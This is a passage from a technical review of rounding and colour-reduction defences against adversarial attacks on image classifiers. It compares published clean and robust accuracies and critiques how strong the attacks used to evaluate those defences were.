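Chen and colleagues provide the most useful worked example. They attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at each colour depth, using 40 steps of BPDA and an $L_\infty$ budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Levels | Clean, not retrained | Robust, not retrained | Clean, retrained | Robust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | – | – |
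| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 94.81% | 6.10% |
| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 80.38% | 46.44% |

Rounding without retraining is a poor trade-off at every depth. Reducing 256 levels to 16 lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.5. Reducing further to 8 levels lowers clean accuracy by another nine points and raises robust accuracy by another 2.4.

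Retraining improves the trade-off considerably. With retraining, the defender loses 0.8 points and gains 9.6 at 16 levels, and loses 2.7 points and gains 23.9 at 8 levels. A defender who skips it because rounding is supposed to need no training therefore misses most of the benefit.

Even the best robust accuracy is low given how little the attacker can change. With 2 levels and a budget of 2, only about 48 of a photograph's 3,072 values can change level, if the values are evenly spread. Changing some of those 48 fooled the retrained network on 42% of the photographs it had classified correctly. At a budget of 0.3, the attacker can change about as many pixels in the median MNIST digit, but the corresponding retrained network lost only 18% of its correct answers. Robustness therefore depends on the classifier's sensitivity as well as the number of values the attacker can change, and the CIFAR-10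 network was much more sensitive.

### How much clean accuracy to give up

The plot narrows the choice but doesn't make it, because the remaining depths trade one kind of accuracy for the other. One way to settle it is to estimate the share $p$ of incoming images that will be attacked. If clean accuracy is $C$ and robust accuracy is $R$, overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-p)\,C + p\,R.$$

This treats every mistake as equally serious and assumes every attacker is as strong as the one in the test. A defender who considers some mistakes worse than others can weight the two terms differently.

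With the retrained CIFAR-10 figures, leaving images unrounded gives the highest overall accuracy when $p$ is below about 8%. Sixteen levels are best between 8% and 12%, 8 levels between 12% and 39%, and 2 levels above 39%. Thirty-two levels are never best. Without retraining, rounding to any depth lowers overall accuracy unless attackers have altered nearly half of all images.

When adversarial training is included in the comparison, rounding is no longer the best option at any value of $p$. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a paper on low-compute adversarial training, includes four CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at the same budget of 2. Their clean accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 90.8%, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.5% to 76.1%. The network with 90.81% clean and 74.72% robust accuracy overtakes the unrounded ordinary network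 once $p$ passes 5.6%, before rounding to any depth becomes worthwhile. The networks differ somewhat in design, so the 5.6% is approximate, but the gap in robust accuracy is far too wide for this to change the conclusion.

### Budgets that differ from row to row

The results table published by Chen and colleagues is easy to misread, because the budget changes with the data set and sometimes with the kind of training. These are the settings on the 0 to 255 scale:

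| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5, 100 steps | 76.5, 100 steps |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.5, 100 steps | 25.5, 100 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 40 steps | 8, 40 steps |
| GTSRB | 8, 40 steps | 8, 40 steps |
| ImageNet | 1, 1 step | 4, 10 steps |

For CIFAR-10, the table gives 46.44% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network retrained at 2 levels, with an attack budget of 2. An adversarially trained network without rounding has 45.50% at a budget of 8, which is four times as large. It also has 87.25% clean accuracy, 6.9 points more than the rounded network. The adversarially trained network is better both under attack and on clean images, since its accuracy at a budget of 2 can't be lower than at 8.

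The rows for the ordinary ImageNet network are even weaker evidence, because the attack took a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8, one step of FGSM left accuracy at 32.7%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 3.5%. Chen and colleagues' 30.8% for ImageNet at 8 levels, compared with 27.5% without rounding, could therefore be very different under a stronger attack.

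### Rounding an adversarially trained network

A defender can also round the input of an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8.

| Levels | Clean, not retrained | Robust, not retrained | Clean, retrained | Robust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 87.25% | 45.50% | – | – |
| 32 | 87.20% | 47.20% | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 16 | 87.09% | 47.11% | 87.65% | 47.18% |
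| 8 | 86.51% | 46.80% | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 2 | 74.59% | 34.30% | 78.35% | 38.32% |

Rounding reduces accuracy on clean images much less for this network than for the ordinary one. The loss is 0.16 points instead of 2.30 at 16 levels, and 0.74 instead of 11.35 at 8 levels. This makes sense, because rounding to 16 levels moves a pixel value by at most 8.5, and the network had been trained to tolerate changes of up to 8.

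The gain in robust accuracy is also small, at most 1.7 points, and some or all of it may come from a weaker attack. If rounding were cancelling perturbations, the gain should grow as the levels get further apart, as it does for the ordinary network. Here it shrinks, from 1.7 points at 32 levels to 1.6 at 16 and 1.3 at 8. At 32 levels and a budget of 8, the attacker can push almost every value across a threshold, so rounding can give little protection. The attack on the rounded network used BPDA's approximate gradients, whereas the attack on the unrounded one used exact gradients. This could have made the attack on the rounded network slightly weaker, which would produce a gain of about this size at every depth.

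The choice of attack can change a result by more than that. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a CIFAR-10 network scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same budget of 8.

At 2 levels, rounding does real harm. It lowers robust accuracy by 11 points without retraining and 7 points with it.

### The best current figures for comparison

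Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2018, so the 45.50% above is no longer the right figure to compare rounding with. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each entry with AutoAttack. At a budget of 8, the networks average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust, a very large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

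A more modest network, the WideResNet-28-10 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), comes fairly close, with 93.17% clean and 67.86% robust accuracy. Its training set included artificial photographs generated by a diffusion model. The ordinary network that Chen and colleagues retrained at 8 levels had 92.27% clean accuracy, and 28.13% robust accuracy at a quarter of the budget. The newer network is ahead on both, though it needed far more training.

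Defenders with little computing power also have better options than rounding. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy at a budget of 8 for ResNet-18, a small network, with a method that uses a fraction of the compute of full PGD training.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, a loss that papers on it often leave out. Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points, which is more than the loss from rounding to 16 levels. A defender who can accept a loss of only a point or two of clean accuracy may still prefer rounding with retraining, but should expect robust accuracy closer to 14% than to 50%, even at a budget of 2.

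### Traffic signs, clothing and ImageNet

GTSRB falls between digits and ordinary photographs. At a budget of 8, the results of Chen and colleagues without retraining were as follows.

| Levels | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: robust | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 97.35% | 7.83% | 94.11% | 74.34% |
| 32 | 97.34% | 9.93% | 94.02% | 75.45% |
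| 16 | 97.15% | 13.88% | 93.85% | 75.66% |
| 8 | 95.06% | 18.28% | 93.08% | 74.46% |
| 2 | 61.91% | 32.12% | 68.43% | 55.55% |

Using sixteen levels raises the ordinary network's robust accuracy by six points and lowers its clean accuracy by 0.2 points, a much better trade-off than on CIFAR-10. But adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 66.5 points while lowering clean accuracy by 3.2.

Retraining the ordinary network barely helped here. At 8 levels, it raised robust accuracy from 18.28% to 18.47%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had tripled robust accuracy. The attacker's larger budget is a likely reason. At 8 levels, a budget of 2 lets the attacker change the level of about 11% of evenly spread pixel values, and a budget of 8 lets them change about 44%.

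Combining adversarial training, 16 levels and retraining gave the best GTSRB result, with 94.96% clean and 76.65% robust accuracy, 0.9 and 2.3 points above the unrounded network. However, the retrained network was trained for longer. Giving the unrounded network the same extra training would have shown how much of the gain came from rounding.

Fashion-MNIST has many more greys than MNIST, but Chen and colleagues tried only 2 levels on it, at a budget of 0.1. Rounding raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy from zero to 38.07% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. Retraining raised robust accuracy to 41.41% and clean accuracy to 86.44%. An adversarially trained network without rounding had almost the same clean accuracy (86.26%) but much higher robust accuracy (71.53%). Rounding that network's input lowered its robust accuracy to 66.52%, or 69.99% after retraining. So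 on clothing images, 2 levels help an otherwise undefended classifier but harm one that already has a good defence. Four or 8 levels might have worked better.

Among sets of photographs, rounding gave an adversarially trained network its largest relative gain on ImageNet. With 8 levels, robust accuracy at a budget of 4 rose from 5.2% to 12.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.0%. But the network had hardly any robustness to begin with. The 30 ImageNet networks that Bunzel lists average 46.69% at the same budget, probably on harder images. Chen and colleagues used pictures from a competition, on which their ordinary network scored 94.5%, whereas the highest figure that Bunzel cites for any ordinary network on the standard test images is 91.0%.

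### Digits and learned thresholds

On MNIST, where most pixels lie far from the threshold, 2 levels are the natural choice. The clean cost is negligible and the gain under $L_\infty$ is large. At a budget of 0.3, Chen and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rounding | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, 2 levels | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| Ordinary, 2 levels, retrained | 99.09% | 80.91% |
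| Adversarially trained, no rounding | 98.40% | 92.72% |
| Adversarially trained, 2 levels | 98.18% | 97.32% |
| Adversarially trained, 2 levels, retrained | 98.49% | 92.89% |

The robust figures are probably too high, since Schott and colleagues found lower ones for comparable networks when they ran many more attacks.

Combining rounding with adversarial training looks best, as it did when Xu and colleagues tested it against attacks that ignored the rounding. Surprisingly, further training on rounded images removed nearly all the gain.

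A possible explanation lies in what adversarial training does to a digit classifier. Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust MNIST networks, which has 32 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides over the image. Only 3 of the 32 were in use, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. A filter of this kind computes

$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel $x$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The output is zero until the pixel passes the value $\beta/\alpha$ and then rises in a straight line. The network had taught itself to ignore faint greys, much as 1-bit rounding does.

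The learned thresholds suit the budget used in training. Accuracy dropped sharply once the budget slightly exceeded 0.3, probably because black pixels could then rise above a learned threshold. This would explain why, in experiments by Xu and colleagues, the same kind of network failed on most digits at a budget of 0.4 but held up when its input was first rounded to 1 bit. At that budget, a black pixel still couldn't reach the rounding threshold of 0.5.

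These filters may also have kept the attack that produced the 97.32% from finding weaknesses. BPDA takes its gradient at the rounded image, in which every pixel is 0 or 1. At 0, a filter of this form is switched off and its slope is zero. The attack therefore has no gradient for a dark grey pixel that has rounded to black, even if the budget is large enough to push it past 0.5 and turn it white. If retraining changed the filters, it may have exposed those pixels to the attack, in which case 92.89% is the more accurate figure for both networks. Or retraining may have made the network worse. Running a gradient-free attack on both networks would help to decide between these explanations.

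Other researchers have also linked such filters to masked gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes threshold filters in an MNIST network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. The filters did not appear in networks trained against $L_2$ attacks or against $L_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Networks with these filters were often vulnerable to attacks that use no gradients, although the number of filters did not reliably predict how vulnerable a network was.

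Thresholds alone are not enough to make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. Rounding an ordinary network's input did far better in the table above. One difference is that a threshold filter removes small changes only to dark pixels, those below the threshold, whereas rounding to 2 levels also removes small changes to white pixels.

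### Data that are already close to black and white

Rounding changes an image after the attacker has altered it. Ding and colleagues studied what happens when the images are closer to black and white before the attack begins. They changed the CIFAR-10 photographs with the formula

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2},$$

where $p$ is the saturation level. At $p = 2$ the photograph stays as it is. Higher levels push every channel value away from the middle of the range, so that 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.83 at level 8. At an infinite level every value becomes 0 or 1. They then trained and attacked a new network on each version, with a budget of 8.

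| Saturation level | Ordinary training: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy nearly doubles, while the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy falls by about five points. Ding and colleagues found the reverse on MNIST when they blurred the digits, which added greys. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 fell from 98.1% on pure black-and-white digits to 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most blurred ones. Networks given ordinary training reached at least 98.5% clean accuracy on every version.

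The 79.7% figure does not measure the robust accuracy of 1-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, because the attacker in this experiment started from a photograph whose values were already all 0 or 1. A budget of 8 can move a 0 only to 0.03, which is far below the rounding threshold of 0.5. In a real rounding defence, the attacker starts from the original photograph and can push values just below 0.5 over the threshold. Chen and colleagues tested that case with an adversarially trained network at the same depth and budget. After retraining, the network had 78.35% clean accuracy, close to the 80.0% here, but only 38.32% robust accuracy. That is about 41 points below 79.7%, and the difference is roughly the accuracy the defender loses because the attacker can alter the image before it is rounded.

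Applying the saturation formula to incoming photographs would not avoid the problem. At level 8, it maps values of 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.31 and 0.69, increasing the difference between them from 0.02 to 0.38.

It is not fully clear why near-binary data make a network so much more robust. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy hardly changed when they let the attack go outside the range of pixel values. This suggests that the effect does not come mainly from attackers having less room at the ends of the range, where a black pixel can't get darker. Greater distances between the classes explain at most part of the effect. Robust accuracy was still higher on black-and-white digits than on a blurred set, at 98.6% compared with 91.3%, after the contrast of the black-and-white digits was reduced until their classes were as close together as those in the blurred set.

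In their experiments, brightening or darkening the CIFAR-10 photographs barely changed clean accuracy but considerably changed robust accuracy after adversarial training. Changing the exposure also moves pixels towards or away from the rounding thresholds, so a depth chosen on pictures from one camera may not suit another. A defender can't detect the difference by measuring clean accuracy alone.

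## Replacing evenly spaced levels

Evenly spaced levels are the same for every collection of images. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was one reason rounding did so badly on photographs. They illustrated the problem with two classes of single-pixel images, one with values near 0.6 and the other with values near 1. If the levels are 0 and 1, both classes round to 1 and no classifier can tell them apart. Moving the lower level to 0.6 puts the rounding threshold at 0.8, so an attacker has to change a pixel by about 0.2 to change its level.

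Adding a third evenly spaced level at 0.5 would also separate the classes, but the threshold would be at 0.75, only 0.15 from the first class, so fitting the levels to the data still gives a wider margin. On real photographs, that advantage depends on finding gaps between the colours in which to place the thresholds.

### Palettes drawn from the training images

Chen and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced levels with a palette, a fixed list of permitted colours taken from the training images. The defence changes each pixel to the nearest palette colour, so it rounds the three channels together. They built palettes in two ways.

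Density-based selection looks for common colours that are well separated:

1. Count how often each exact colour occurs in the training images.
2. Add the most common colour to the palette.
3. Discard every pixel within a distance $r$ of that colour.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the palette has $k$ colours.

Any two palette colours then differ by more than $r$ in at least one channel. For the 300-colour CIFAR-10 palette, $r$ was 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, about the step between 16 evenly spaced levels. With that separation and a perturbation budget of 8, only a pixel that exactly matches a palette colour is guaranteed to still map to that colour after an attack. The method also favours greys, which are the most common colours in CIFAR-10 but represent vivid colours poorly.

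The other method, k-medoids, tries to reproduce the training images as closely as possible:

1. Pick $k$ training pixels at random as the first palette.
2. Add up the distances from all training pixels to their nearest palette colours.
3. Try swapping a palette colour for another pixel's colour, and keep the swap if the total falls.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

This sets no minimum distance between colours.

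For each kind of rounding, the table shows the highest robust accuracy across all the numbers of levels or colours tried. The rounding was added to an adversarially trained network without retraining it. The attack was BPDA with soft rounding, at the same budgets as in the tests of evenly spaced levels.

| Data set | No rounding | Even levels | Density palette | k-medoids palette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
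| MNIST | 92.72% | 97.32% | 97.24% | 97.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.53% | 66.52% | 66.52% | 73.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.50% | 47.20% | 46.90% | 46.68% |
| GTSRB | 74.34% | 75.66% | 75.54% | 75.56% |
| ImageNet | 5.2% | 12.9% | 16.0% | 12.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the 300-colour density palette raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, slightly less than 32 even levels did. As with even spacing, the attack's approximate gradients could explain a gain of that size. On ImageNet, the density palette did better than even levels, but the network still misclassified about five in six attacked images.

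Fitting levels to the data clearly succeeded only on Fashion-MNIST. The density method scored the same as even spacing there, so it evidently put its threshold in the same place. The k-medoids palette beat both in every comparison. After retraining, an ordinary network reached 51.53% robust accuracy with the palette, compared with 41.41% for even levels, and its clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher. An adversarially trained network reached 87.58% clean and 74.32% robust accuracy after retraining, both higher than for the unrounded network. Retraining meant extra training for that network, but its robust accuracy had already risen by 2.1 points before then, so the palette accounts for some of the gain.

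With two levels and greyscale images, the threshold alone determines which pixels an attacker can push across it. So a defender could look for the same benefit by trying a range of thresholds, without clustering.

On CIFAR-10, palettes looked most useful for an ordinary network retrained on rounded images. At a budget of 2, 300 colours from the density method gave 94.40% clean and 20.50% robust accuracy, while 16 even levels gave similar clean accuracy and 13.84% robust accuracy. This advantage disappeared at a larger budget. *Essential Features* (Feng, Feng and Prakash, 2020) used the density palettes as a baseline for its own method, and the baseline's retrained CIFAR-10 network kept only 0.09% robust accuracy at a budget of 8.

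Feng and colleagues also tried Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. On MNIST, an ordinary network retrained with a two-level palette scored 79.79% under the gradient attack but 1.6% under Square Attack, on 500 images. If the 1.6% is right, the accuracy of about 80% that Chen and colleagues measured for a similar network was high mostly because the attack was weak. But the 1.6% may be a mistake. When Feng and colleagues put the same palette in front of a network they had not retrained, accuracy under Square Attack was 78.0%. An undefended network scored 0.0%, so 1.6% is about what they would have measured if they had left the palette out.

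### A palette for each image

A single image can have well-separated colours even if the whole collection does not. A stop sign is mostly red and white, and a photograph of a flamingo on water needs pink and blue. Feng and colleagues therefore proposed choosing a separate palette for each image.

They supported the idea with a proof about digits redrawn in two shades of grey at least $w$ apart. Any fixed palette fails on some of these images, because one of the greys may lie exactly on a threshold. Their alternative finds the widest gap between the grey values in the image and splits the pixels into two groups there. They state that any perturbation smaller than $w/2$ leaves these groups unchanged.

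The correct limit is $w/4$. Suppose the greys are 0.3 and 0.7, so $w$ is 0.4, and the attacker has a budget of 0.15. The attacker moves half of the dark pixels to 0.15 and the other half to 0.45, then moves the light pixels to 0.55. The widest gap is now between 0.15 and 0.45, inside the dark group, so the rule splits the image in the wrong place. A palette for each image still beats a fixed one in this example, but by half the margin stated in the proof.

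The full method, Essential Features, combines blurring with colour reduction:

1. Measure how sharply each part of the image changes. Blur flat areas strongly and edges lightly.
2. Shrink a copy of the blurred image to 32 by 32 pixels and group its colours by k-means, which replaces each group with its average colour.
3. Go through the list of averages and drop any that is too close to one already accepted. The minimum distance is three times the attacker's budget.
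4. Give each pixel of the blurred full-size image the nearest remaining colour.

The blurring is meant to remove isolated changes, so that an attacker has to shift whole regions.

Feng and colleagues reported the largest $L_\infty$ gains on RESISC45, which contains aerial photographs of 45 kinds of scene, and Imagenette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Both datasets have fairly large images. They used fast adversarial training throughout and measured how much each part contributed.

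| Defence | RESISC45: clean | RESISC45: robust | Imagenette: clean | Imagenette: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 82.00% | 43.89% | 93.58% | 75.97% |
| Essential Features added without retraining | 62.02% | 27.22% | 90.93% | 74.93% |
| Trained with blurring only | 84.07% | 41.38% | 94.45% | 76.2% |
| Trained with colour reduction only | 83.44% | 45.24% | 94.75% | 79.90% |
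| Trained with both | 88.24% | 53.33% | 95.34% | 80.71% |

Adding the method to an already trained network made it less robust, so the gains require training on the processed images. On Imagenette, colour reduction accounted for most of the improvement. On RESISC45, colour reduction alone added 1.4 points and blurring alone removed 2.5, but together they added 9.4. Clean accuracy also rose, by 6.2 points on RESISC45, which is odd because the processing discards detail. The processing may have weakened the attacks used in training, and adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy less when the attacks are weaker.

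The method worked less well on smaller images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only slightly, from 51.72% to 51.97%. On traffic signs it fell from 78.24% to 73.25%, probably because the method blurs the small numerals that distinguish speed limits.

The attack was PGD, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 40 steps on RESISC45, and a budget of 4/255 and 10 steps on Imagenette. It used BPDA for the colour reduction, replacing it with the identity in the backward pass, and the exact gradient for the blurring, treating the blur strength at each pixel as fixed. The 10 steps used on Imagenette are few for an attack with approximate gradients.

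Square Attack gave a different ranking on RESISC45. On 500 images, the network with adversarial training alone kept 63.8% accuracy, and the one with Essential Features kept 50.6%. Feng and colleagues note that 50.6% is within sampling error of the 53.33% under PGD, and conclude that their gradient attack was reasonable. But on the plain network, PGD reduced accuracy by about 20 points more than Square Attack did. PGD had no such advantage against Essential Features, which suggests that the processing was hiding useful gradients and that a better attack would reduce the 53.33% considerably. On Imagenette, the network with Essential Features was more accurate under both attacks, although its lead under Square Attack was only 2.2 points.

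The gains were larger for $L_2$ attacks. On RESISC45, robust accuracy rose from 12.09% to 52.44%, and colour reduction alone raised it to 30.80%. Blurring followed by colour reduction should remove the large changes to isolated pixels that $L_2$ attacks allow. However, the networks had trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks, and Feng and colleagues did not compare them with a network trained on $L_2$ attacks.

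Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also influence the palette. Shifting the colour of a large region changes the average colour of its group. A smaller shift may be enough when two averages are almost exactly the minimum distance apart, because it can determine whether one of them stays in the palette. If that average is dropped, every pixel that would have had that colour changes at once.

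The minimum distance between palette colours also gives less protection than it appears to. At a budget of 8, two palette colours must be at least 24 apart in Euclidean distance. Two greys at that distance differ by only about 14 in each channel, so their midpoint is about 7 from each in every channel. An attacker who changes all three channels of a pixel by 8 can therefore switch it from one grey to the other, even if the palette stays fixed.

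The gradient attack was poorly suited to exploiting any of this. It computed gradients as if colour reduction were the identity function, so it treated each pixel's output as depending only on that pixel and ignored the pixel's effect on the palette. Feng and colleagues tried changing the attack's objective to favour adding edges or using few colours, but neither change helped. They did not try an attack designed to change which colours stay in the palette.

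### Dithering

Dithering keeps the levels in place but changes how pixels are assigned to them. The Floyd–Steinberg method works through an image row by row, rounding each pixel to the nearest level and spreading the rounding error over neighbours it has not yet reached. With levels 0 and 255, a pixel of 100 becomes 0, leaving an error of 100. The pixel to its right receives 7/16 of that error, so if it was also 100, it rises to about 144 and becomes 255. A flat grey area of 100 becomes a pattern of black and white dots, about 39% of them white, and its average brightness stays close to 100, whereas plain rounding would turn the whole area black.

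*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, without changing its weights. The table gives the network's accuracy on photographs of everyday objects at an $L_\infty$ budget of 3/255, under attacks computed without taking the processing into account. The SIA attack averages gradients over randomly distorted copies of the image so that its perturbations still work after the image is changed.

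| Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| 3 levels, plain rounding | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| 3 levels, dithered | 91.74% | 87.81% | 75.23% |
| 8 levels, dithered | 93.71% | 56.49% | 6.42% |
| Blurring only | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| 3 levels, dithered, then blurred | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |

At 3 levels, dithering beat plain rounding by 7.7 points under PGD and by 5.9 points on clean images, so its main benefit is a more recognisable picture. Since dithering roughly preserves the average brightness of each small area, it should also preserve an attacker's change to that average. Blurring alone did about as well against PGD as dithering and blurring together, but the combination did ten points better against SIA.

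Dithering lowered scores on clean images less for larger networks. In an image-retrieval test with three sizes of DINOv2, dithering to 3 levels lowered the score by 7.3 points for the smallest of the three and by 0.3 for the largest.

Belousov and colleagues also used the straight-through estimator to run an attack meant to account for the defence. It lowered accuracy with dithering and blurring only from 79.55% to 77.33%, and they concluded that the defence remained effective. The attack was probably too weak to support this conclusion. Using the defence's own 3 levels at every step should have made it stronger, but accuracy was then 89.91%, about ten points higher than under the attack that ignored the defence.

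The attack also seems to have left out the blurring. Blurring has an exact gradient that an attacker can use, yet the supposedly adaptive attack still left 67.37% accuracy when blurring was the only defence. Dithering followed by blurring produces nearly the same picture as blurring alone, so an obvious next test is to attack the blurred network with its exact gradient and then check the results with dithering included.

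An earlier dithering defence relied on the attack coming after the dithering. Aprilpyone, Kinoshita and Kiya (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness by One Bit Double Quantization for Visual Classification*, trained a classifier on images dithered to 1 bit per channel. At test time, the system dithers the image, the attacker alters the dithered version, and the system rounds it again. They call the altered images "subsequent adversarial examples". *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) reports that the defence was tested against three white-box attacks on two data sets and did better than traditional defences, but objects that it cannot handle changes made before the dithering.

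If the defender dithers the image before an attacker has access to it, the attacker starts from values of 0 or 1, as with the fully saturated photographs of Ding and colleagues. A second rounding with its threshold at 0.5 then cancels any $L_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 0.5. The guarantee only applies in that order, for example when a camera dithers the image internally and the attacker intercepts its output. It does not hold against an attacker who uploads an altered photograph.

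### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) changed how the rounded value enters the network. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value $x$ with a list of $l$ zeros and ones, in which entry $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds 0.1 through 0.6 but not 0.7. A colour pixel becomes 30 numbers instead of three, so the defender has to widen the network's first layer and train the network on the encoded images.

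The aim was to break the nearly linear response that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. In an ordinary network, the first layer multiplies a pixel by a single weight, so doubling the change to the pixel doubles its effect. With the encoding, each entry has its own weight $w_k$, and the pixel contributes

$$\sum_{k\,:\,x > k/l} w_k.$$

The network can learn to ignore differences between dark values, for example, while responding strongly to differences between light ones. But the encoding carries no more information than rounding to ten levels. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach many encoded versions of a photograph, just as with rounding. With ten levels and a budget of 8, about 56% of evenly spread values are close enough to one of the nine thresholds for an attacker to push them across it.

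Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported raising the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. Because the encoding has no useful gradient, they designed their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent, which searches over the encoded values. They used it for both training and testing.

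Athalye and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with BPDA. Their stand-in for entry $k$ was $x - k/l$, limited to the range 0 to 1. Its slope is 1 for thresholds below the pixel's value and 0 for the others. (They wrote that rounding the stand-in down recovers the encoding, but that would give 0 for almost every entry, so they must have meant rounding up.) The results at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 were as follows.

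| CIFAR-10 network | Original attack | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable protection. Even at half the budget, accuracy was only 1%. The encoding combined with adversarial training reached 30% accuracy, 17 points lower than adversarial training alone, so the remaining accuracy came from the adversarial training.

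This does not prove that the encoding itself makes a network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one. Training with BPDA might have closed some of the gap, but they did not test that. The original results also contained a sign of masked gradients, since images made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

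An attacker does not need to know about the encoding. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked the same adversarially trained network using only the scores it gives each class. They sent it photographs with random noise added, trained four ordinary networks to reproduce its scores, and attacked those. They eventually fooled the encoded network with all 100 photographs they tried. The average $L_2$ change was 2.79, or roughly 13 grey levels per value, which is more than a budget of 0.031 allows.

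### Training the thresholds or the network

A network can also learn the thresholds during training. Rounding has no useful slope to learn from, so the designer has to replace it with a smooth curve, which an attacker can then use in BPDA. Training on clean images also does not reward moving a threshold away from pixels that an attacker could push across it. On photographs, moving a threshold mostly changes which pixels can cross it and has much less effect on how many can. The gain on Fashion-MNIST suggests that learned thresholds help more when pixel values are unevenly spread.

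*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) uses rounding only to train the classifier. The classifier learns to form similar internal features from an image and a coarser copy of it, made by setting the last few bits of each pixel value to 0. Setting the last four bits to 0, for example, changes 200 (11001000 in binary) to 192 (11000000). Before this step, the method adds random noise to the image, so that pixel values near a threshold can end up on either side of it.

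The difference between the two versions acts as a small perturbation. It follows local patterns in the picture, so it resembles an adversarial perturbation more than random noise does. The network therefore gets some of the benefit of adversarial training without the need to run an attack for every batch of images.

The trained classifier takes unrounded images, so any robustness it has must come from the training, and a tester can measure it with exact gradients, without BPDA.

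## Rounding at random

The rounding rules described so far always give the same result for the same image, so an attacker can work out in advance which pixels lie close to a threshold. A defender can prevent this by shifting the thresholds at random for each new image, as Xu and colleagues tried in their attack detector.

The simplest way to shift the rounding thresholds is to add random noise to each pixel before rounding, since adding 3 to a pixel has the same effect as lowering its thresholds by 3. Suppose the step is 17, as at 4 bits, and the noise is uniform between -8.5 and 8.5. A pixel of 92 lies between the levels 85 and 102. Without noise, it always rounds to 85, and an attacker who adds 2 makes it round to 102 every time. With noise, 92 rounds to 102 41% of the time and 94 does so 53% of the time, so the attacker's change raises the chance of getting 102 by only 12 percentage points.

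But the noise also exposes pixels that fixed rounding protected. Under fixed rounding, a pixel of 97 becomes 102 whether or not the attacker adds 2. With the noise, adding 2 raises its chance of becoming 102 by the same 12 percentage points. Except near the ends of the range, each pixel's average rounded value equals its original value, so the attacker's average effect is as large as before.

The attacker can no longer predict the rounded image, and so needs a perturbation that works on most random draws. But random rounding also gives the attacker a usable slope, because the average loss over all draws changes smoothly with the image, even though the loss for any single draw is still flat between thresholds.

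### Averaging the gradient over many draws

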